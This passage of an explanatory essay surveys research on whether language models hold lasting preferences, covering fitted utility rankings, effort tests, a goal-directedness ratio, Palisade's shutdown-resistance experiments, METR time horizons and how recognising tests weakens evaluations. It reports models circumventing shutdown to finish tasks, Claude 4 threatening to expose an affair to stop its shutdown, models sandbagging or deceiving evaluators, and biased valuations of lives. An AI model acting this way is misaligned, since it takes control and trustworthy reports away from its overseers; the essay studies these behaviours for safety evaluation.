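Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

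These fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

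Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. The researchers note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

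The wording of the questions may have produced some of this. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint let a model value lives equally, with a four-point scale without one. On the four-point scale, the model ranked the people of some countries above others. The paper argues that the missing neutral option explains such results. A forced choice also can't reveal the gaps that Thornley thinks an agent's preferences might safely contain, because the model has to answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference.

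The rankings aren't just a product of one phrasing, though. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), older questionnaires gave different results when researchers changed the language or the order of the questions. The choices that Mazeika and colleagues studied stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages and when unrelated text was added. This is some evidence of stability across requests, but every request was still a question about which outcome the model preferred.

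### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A preference over world states has to guide what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether these rankings guide behaviour. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the model had ranked the promised outcome high or low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome each prompt had promised. This setup resembles offering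 a gain after the episode, because the sponsor would pay only once the work was finished.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for greater effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no stated cause | 40.5% |

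The first result, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvements. The rankings therefore seem to do little to motivate these models, at least in writing tasks. That fits Drexler's view better than the claim that coherent choices reveal a drive to bring about the preferred outcomes.

The last row complicates this conclusion, because the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, even after the team removed outright refusals. What would happen after a task can therefore affect what a model produces, either because the model predicts the harm or because training taught it to respond badly to certain subjects. Zhou and Ackerman also describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about donations matched their preferences, but that the results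 for task performance were mixed or null. For planners, advice matters more than essay quality, because a planner can favour an outcome by recommending a different plan, without working harder.

None of the seven models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a model may not believe that an imaginary sponsor will pay. The result is good evidence that a model can have a consistent ranking without putting much effort into acting on it, but it doesn't show that every model is like this.

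### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied effort towards goals that people supply. They wanted to separate trying hard from being able, so they defined goal-directedness as a ratio:

```
goal-directedness  =  (actual result − random result)  /  (result with full use of abilities − random result)
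```

Suppose choosing at random produces a tower 15 centimetres high, and the model builds one of 16.5 centimetres when it is capable of building one of 17. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

The team tested eight models on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler that gave slightly different readings each time. The team separately measured how accurately the model could estimate one block's height when that was its only task, and calculated how good its towers would be if it measured that accurately throughout. In other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or build them while some of its actions went wrong.

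Most models performed below their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that willingness to use one's abilities is a fairly general trait.

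Another task comes close to Soares's criterion. A tower of 15 blocks falls down partway through the task, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were more likely to rebuild. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to how persistent current systems are.

Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt, and they point out that a model may also have learned to keep answers short or finish quickly. Low effort might therefore reflect a competing aim. Testers could use the same ratio when they swap goals. If the clinic's planner scored 0.95 when asked to keep roads open and 0.60 when asked to close them, differences in ability wouldn't explain the gap, unless the planner had also held back in the separate tests of its abilities.

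### Shutdown during a task

Resistance to shutdown is a more direct sign of steering, and Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran the best-known tests of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes these tests and a reply by researchers at Google DeepMind. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next request would run a script to shut them down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

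OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the team added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the team made clear that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

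Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared when the researchers told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems until the shutdown script ran. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one.

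That second explanation helps distinguish between two possible motives. If the models wanted to survive, learning that someone was about to wipe them should have made them resist more. If they were trying to follow instructions and thought that finishing the problems came first, a clear reason for the shutdown should have made them resist less. The result supports the instruction-following account. It also fits the view that the goal is an input, since changing the prompt changed what the models did.

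Even so, the original behaviour counts as steering, because the models got around an obstacle to finishing their task though nobody had told them to. An operator who forgets to say that shutdown takes priority has a problem whatever the model's motive. Grok 4 also ignored a fairly plain instruction most of the time.

Thorstad adds that the tests involved one kind of task, that finishing it would have harmed nobody, and that most of the thirteen models gave little sign of resistance. He thinks this is far from enough evidence that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Unfinished maths problems can't explain this threat, which is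 a reason not to extend the DeepMind researchers' explanation to every case of resistance. However, a single fictional scenario doesn't show that the preference was lasting.

### Longer tasks since 2023

Soares thought it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for AI systems to become good at long tasks without wanting things more. Christiano asked him in 2023 which tasks would change his mind. Systems have since improved enough to make his question a serious one.

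METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR revised its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with the warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

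Soares can point out that newer systems show more of the persistence he described. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a clear example. Christiano can reply that he asked whether the goal changes when the prompt does. In Palisade's tests, the goal usually did change once the instructions were clear.

METR's figures are not enough to decide between them. A 16-hour task is one that takes a person 16 hours, and a model that completes it in 40 minutes may have met few of the surprises that Soares thought would require wanting. The figures also measure only success, so a system with a lasting preference and a system that takes its goal from the prompt could have the same time horizon. To test Soares's claim, researchers would need to run the four tests on a series of models with increasing time horizons. If k stayed near zero while the horizon grew from minutes to days, the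 connection he proposed would hold only for persistence within a task.

### When a model recognizes a test

All of these tests depend on the planner treating a test like any other request. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well when that serves those aims. The paper cites work in which models deceived their evaluators or deliberately underperformed, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

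We can calculate how much this weakens a test. Suppose testers begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that a planner has a certain lasting preference. A planner without it always passes. A planner with it fails 80% of the tests that it takes for real requests and passes every test that it recognizes:

| Share of tests the planner recognizes | Chance that a planner with the preference passes | Chance that it has the preference, after one pass |
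|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.48 |

One pass reduces the testers' suspicion from 50% to 17% if the planner cannot recognize tests, but barely reduces it if the planner has a 90% chance of recognizing them. More tests help only if the planner fails to recognize some of them. If every test has the same artificial style, a planner that recognizes one will probably recognize them all, so a thousand passes may provide little more evidence than one.

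Bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret when a model recognises that a scenario is fictional. A model that identifies the emails about the supervisor as fiction might write a blackmail message because it seems to fit the story. Its behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do to a real supervisor.

Behaving differently in a test doesn't by itself show that a model has a lasting preference. The model may have learned in training to answer certain kinds of questions carefully. But if a planner conceals an aim so that developers won't remove it, it is protecting that aim for future episodes, which would be a lasting preference. Developers are most likely to overlook such a preference when the planner can recognize their tests.

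Testers can make tests harder to recognize by taking real requests and changing one detail. The clinic could use an ordinary morning's records, change the price of one route, and see whether the advice changes as it should. Testers can also vary what the planner believes about the test, for example by telling it in half of the cases that nobody will use the results to retrain it. If it accepts the extra processors only in those cases, the difference is evidence of concealment. If it behaves the same either way, it may have no concealed preference, or it may not have believed the testers.
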